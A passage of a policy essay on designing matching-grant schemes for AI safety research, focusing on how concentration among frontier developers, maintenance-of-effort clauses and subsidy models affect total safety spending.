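| No scheme | $0 | $0 | $750 million | $750 million |
| Public grant alone | $100 million | $0 | $750 million | $850 million |
| Specimen rule, and everyone complies | $100 million | $100 million | $750 million | $950 million |
| Same rule with a 90 per cent minimum, and everyone cuts to it | $100 million | $100 million | $675 million | $875 million |
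| Specimen rule, but A hides a $50 million cut | $100 million | $100 million | $700 million | $900 million |

The fourth row shows why the rule doesn't copy the 90 per cent minimum from the schools law. The developers' own budgets are much larger than the match, so cutting those budgets by 10 per cent would let them recover $75 million of the $100 million they had paid. The stricter special education rule is the better model. The auditor would need some discretion in applying it, because it would be hard on a company that had a good reason to cut, such as a project that had succeeded.

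In the last row, A cuts $50 million of real safety research and relabels $50 million of product work to fill the gap. Half of the new private money disappears. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare A's projects with the previous year's and ask why chatbot work had moved to the safety department. A would also need to have reported its earlier spending using the same definition, or it could inflate the later figures unnoticed.

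Under the maintenance clause, B only has to keep its safety research at 1 per cent, while C has to stay at 4 per cent. A legislature that objected to this inequality could add a 2 per cent floor, which would cost B another $150 million, more than the whole match. If C refused to pay its share of the match, it would owe $25 million instead of $12.5 million. A and B would owe nothing extra, and the fund could start work with $187.5 million while the government took C to court.

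## When one developer dominates

The specimen rule divides the match among several developers. If a single company held most of the frontier market, computing power or capability, the same rule would add much less research, and the government would have no other developer to ask for the money. No company is clearly dominant in late 2026, though Anthropic has a large lead in revenue.

### How concentrated the frontier is

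Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), which notes that the two have historically calculated revenue differently. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion, and *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts OpenAI's at $50 billion at the end of November. On those figures, Anthropic has about 62 per cent of the pair's revenue. The whole market is hard to measure because Google and Meta sell AI as part of much larger businesses. Anthropic's share would be below half if developers other than these two together took in more than $31 billion a year.

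The lead is also new. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at about $30 billion at the start of 2026. Anthropic's share was about $9 billion, or 30 per cent.

Computing power is spread more evenly. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much of it five American developers were using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

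| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding the results. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is 4.5 here. The estimates are a year old and uncertain. Google DeepMind could have had as many as 2.5 million, but that would be only 36 per cent of the total if the other estimates are right.

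Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their chips, whereas Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A company in Google's position could perhaps become dominant by refusing to rent chips to its rivals.

Three capability rankings from November 2026 had three different leaders. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in Arena's user votes, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on work in 11 fields, including chip design and law.

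Leads are also short. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Google's best model 50 points, 8 behind Anthropic's. Three weeks later, Google had a model at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and had already taken and lost the lead. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for much more than three months.

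One developer could therefore come to dominate, for example if a rival failed. OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast, and it has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. But it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it is unlikely to fail soon.

### Five firms and one

The earlier one-firm example extends easily to several firms. Suppose five equal firms have 200 each, so together they have the same budget of 1,000, and each cares about research as much as before (a = 0.1). Each firm now benefits from what the other four spend as well as from any public grant. Let g be one firm's research spending, G the total for all five and T the grant. At its best choice of g, each firm keeps

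200 − g = 9(G + T)

for other purposes, where 9 is (1 − a) ÷ a. Adding up the five firms gives

1,000 − G = 45(G + T)

Without a grant, G is 1,000 ÷ 46, or about 22, so each firm spends a little over 4. A single firm with the whole budget spends 100. The five firms would also spend 100 in total if they could sign a binding agreement to contribute equally, so the shortfall of 78 arises because each firm relies on the others.

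An unconditional grant of 50 is more than the five firms wanted in total, so they stop spending, and total research rises from 22 to 50. Given the same grant, the single firm cuts its spending to 55, so total research rises only from 100 to 105.

| Firms sharing a budget of 1,000 | Total without a grant | Total with a grant of 50 | The grant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal firms | 22 | 50 | 28 |
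| Five firms with the computing shares above | 29 | 50 | 21 |
| Two equal firms | 53 | 55 | 3 |
| One firm with 800, four with 50 each | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| One firm | 100 | 105 | 5 |

The grant adds the least research when there are two firms, so having fewer firms doesn't always make a grant less effective. It adds little while firms can still respond by cutting their own spending. Once they have cut it all, each additional public dollar adds a full dollar of research.

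A dominant firm also has more existing research that it can relabel as matching funds. Suppose the government adds a compulsory one-to-one match to its grant and counts existing work toward it. The single firm was going to spend 55 anyway, so it reports 50 of that as its match and adds nothing. The five firms were going to spend nothing, so together they have to spend an additional 50, which doubles total research from 50 to 100.

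Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member who gets a large share of a group's benefit may find it worth paying for a shared good alone, and the smaller members then get it for free. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. In the table, the firm with 800 pays for all of the research and the four small firms pay for none. The large firm still spends only 80, because it ignores the benefit to the others.

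In the earlier example, none of the five developers would pay $50 million on its own for the method for detecting dangerous behaviour. A single company with all 100 million customers would gain $100 million from the method, so it would buy it without a grant. Dominance therefore solves the problem of spillovers between developers, but the company would still ignore the public benefit of reducing harm to outsiders.

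The model understates how much competing firms spend, because it covers only research that benefits them all equally, while real developers also do safety work that improves their own products. The model also assumes that a company cares as much about safety after it becomes dominant. It might care less, since its customers would have nowhere else to go. But *a*, which measures that concern, would have to drop from 0.1 to about 0.022 before the single firm spent as little as the five competing firms.

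### Bargaining with a single payer

In the one-firm example, the company would spend up to 179 of its own money to get a grant of 50. Suppose the government instead offers the same 50 to five equal firms if together they reach a set total, with each paying a fifth. They will accept a total of only about 77, because a firm that backs out still benefits from what the other four have spent.

The government can change this by promising to refund everyone if the total falls short. A firm that backs out then loses the others' contributions as well as the grant, and the five firms will accept a total of up to about 275. So a dominant firm can't hope that others will pay, but the government also can't pressure it with the threat of losing their contributions.

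A dominant firm's refusal to pay is also harder to work around. If one of five firms refuses to pay its 10 towards a match of 50, the other four could pay 12.5 each. If the only large developer refuses, the government has to drop the matching requirement or do without the research. The developer knows this, so the government's threat to withhold the grant, already hard to believe, becomes even less credible.

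The same is true of model access. Researchers who can't study a company's most advanced system can now partly make up for it by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If one developer were two years ahead of everyone else, researchers might need its permission to study any system as advanced as its own.

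A dominant developer could shape the field without rejecting a single project. It would probably employ more safety researchers than anyone else, so graduate students would have good reason to choose subjects that interested it. If it also supplied half of the public fund's money, the fund's managers would have to take more care to keep its goodwill than if the money came from five smaller sponsors.

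A dominant company could also offer a match to avoid regulation. Suppose stricter rules would cost it $500 million a year. If paying $100 million for safety research delayed the rules by a year, the company would save $400 million even if the research were useless. The electricity utilities did something similar when they set up their own research institute to avoid a federal tax. One company could do this more easily than a whole industry, because it wouldn't have to persuade its competitors to pay.

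### Subsidising one competitor in a race

A company far ahead of its rivals has less need to rush, which could make it safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this by modeling developers racing to build a powerful new system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, which harms every developer.

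For a developer that uses X_p of its computing for performance and X_s for safety, the model sets

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α ÷ p^θ

where s is the odds that this developer does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with computing. The most important number is θ. When it is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

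Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its computing for both purposes. This multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If θ is 0.5, odds of 10 to 1 improve to about 11.9 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they worsen to about 8.4 to 1, even though the developer has doubled its safety work. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing for everyone makes a disaster more likely whenever θ exceeds α ÷ β, which is 1 here.

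Unless θ is low, a small subsidy for one developer's computing reduces safety. A very large subsidy raises the chance of avoiding disaster almost to certainty, because the rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can afford to concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on the assumption that the prize is fixed. A company that wanted a more capable system for its own sake might keep working on capability after its rivals had given up.

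They also asked which developer to subsidise when one is twice as productive at improving performance and the subsidy halves its computing costs. When θ is moderately high, subsidising only the more productive developer is best. When θ is higher still, giving no subsidy is best, though subsidising the more productive developer is still better than subsidising the less productive one.

Subsidising the more cautious developer is not always right. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy makes the race safer when the other developer believes safety is far easier to achieve. When their beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy can make things worse, because the less cautious developer may cut corners to keep up and the more cautious one may not be able to make up for it.

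Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer and checked their claims for many combinations of parameter values, but they have not proved the results in general. The subsidy in their model is also for computing that a developer can use as it likes, rather than for safety research. This difference may be smaller in practice, because in the one-firm example an unconditional safety grant of 50 freed 45 of the firm's own money, which it could spend on building a more capable model.

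This is a reason to attach a condition to any money for a leading developer. Jensen and colleagues suggest future work on contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper computing, much like a matching requirement. Their result about very large subsidies is less useful to a government because using it would mean deliberately creating a dominant company, and the model leaves out what that company might then do with its power.

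### One provider selling to many companies

Customers could still put pressure on a dominant developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers' questions. If the model gives bad legal advice, the agency suffers the loss, not the provider. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each company over the price of access. The companies can add their own safety training before competing for customers.

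Each company has a target level of safety, K, that depends on how much accidents cost it and how expensive the training is. If the provider's work contributes P towards that target, the company supplies

K − P

itself, or nothing if P is already larger. Extra safety work by the provider therefore crowds out its customers' work one for one until they have none left to cut.

The provider tends to invest too little because bargaining gives it only part of the gain. While customers still do some training themselves and pay fixed subscription fees, the model's formulas imply that the provider's investment is this fraction of the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit:

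φ^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ))

φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how well its general safety training carries over to customers' particular uses. If both are 0.5, the provider invests a quarter of the best amount. If φ rises to 0.9, it invests 81 per cent of that amount. A provider that can charge more for a safer model has more reason to make one, which supports the idea that a dominant developer needs less outside pressure to invest in safety.

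The table sets out what the model implies for five policies.

| Policy | Total safety while customers do some of the work | Total safety once they do none |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidise the provider's safety work | Unchanged, unless the provider's work comes to exceed K | Rises |
| Subsidise customers' safety work | Rises | Unchanged, unless customers start again |
| Audit the provider against a minimum | Unchanged, unless the minimum exceeds K | Rises if the minimum is binding |
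| Set a minimum for customers' finished systems | Rises if the minimum exceeds K | Rises if the minimum is binding |
| Raise fines for accidents | Rises | Rises |

The result in the first row means that a matching grant paid to a dominant developer might not increase total safety work. The developer might do all the extra work it had promised while its customers cut theirs by the same amount. The subsidy could help the industry in another way, since the companies would collectively like to pay for more of the developer's safety work but can't arrange this through separate negotiations. The paper suggests that a regulator could recover part of the subsidy's cost by taxing the developer and its customers.

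Audits and fines don't need a public research budget, but they reduce the companies' profits. If the minimum is too strict, customers may stop using the AI model or the provider may leave the market. The analysis also assumes perfect enforcement, so the developer can't relabel anything.

More importantly, it covers everyday errors, which customers already pay to avoid, but not catastrophic risks. Even a provider with great bargaining power would gain little in fees from research that made its model less likely to help someone build a weapon.

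### Rules that still work with one payer

A matching requirement for a dominant developer works only if the developer is kept from cutting its existing safety work. The table uses the example above to compare total research under several schemes, assuming the law compels payment.

| Scheme | Five equal firms | One firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 100 |
| Public grant of 50 | 50 | 105 |
| Levy of 50, with no public money | 50 | 100 |
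| Public grant of 50 and a cash match of 50 | 100 | 105 |
| The same, with firms' own safety budgets held at their original level | 122 | 200 |

With five firms, the ordinary cash match adds 78 to total research. With one, it adds only 5, because the firm cuts its own safety budget by almost as much as the scheme provides. A maintenance-of-effort clause, which prevents such cuts, makes the scheme add 100 in either case. The clause is therefore essential when there is only one developer, though it is also useful when there are several.

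The matching requirement is also easier to enforce against a single company. The government can put all its auditors in one place, and they can learn the company's accounts and research well. But they have no similar companies to compare it with. If one of several developers started to record chatbot engineers as safety researchers, an auditor could see that its rivals did not. With only one developer, an auditor would have to rely on the company's own past records, so those records should begin before it becomes dominant.

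Some of the drafting is simpler when one developer dominates, because the law doesn't have to divide the match among developers or stop them from waiting for one another. It should still define whom it covers by size instead of naming the company, so that it applies to any rival that later grows large enough.

Quadratic funding stops working, because the government adds nothing to a project with a single backer. A fund could instead invite contributions from the companies that build on the developer's model. If ten of them gave $100,000 each to a project, it would receive $10 million in total, including $9 million from the government. These companies know which failures cost them money, but some might not want to back research that could embarrass their only supplier.

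When one developer dominates, a separate legal duty to provide model access becomes more important because researchers can't turn to a competitor. Control of the fund also matters more. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors agree on its board members. This works partly because its private money comes from many car and engine makers. A single AI developer with the same right could block any candidate it disliked. It would be safer for the government and scientific bodies to choose the board, and for the developer to have only a right to comment.

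A fund with one private source also depends on that company staying in business. If the company fails, the fund loses all its private money, possibly in the middle of projects that take years, whereas a fund with five equal contributors would lose only a fifth if one failed. The law could require the developer to pay several years' contributions in advance, which would also make it harder for the developer to threaten the fund over an unwelcome result.

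Finally, the law should state that paying the match doesn't exempt the developer from any other safety rule, present or future. This would prevent the developer from claiming that it had already paid for an exemption, though it could still point to its generosity when lobbying against new regulation.
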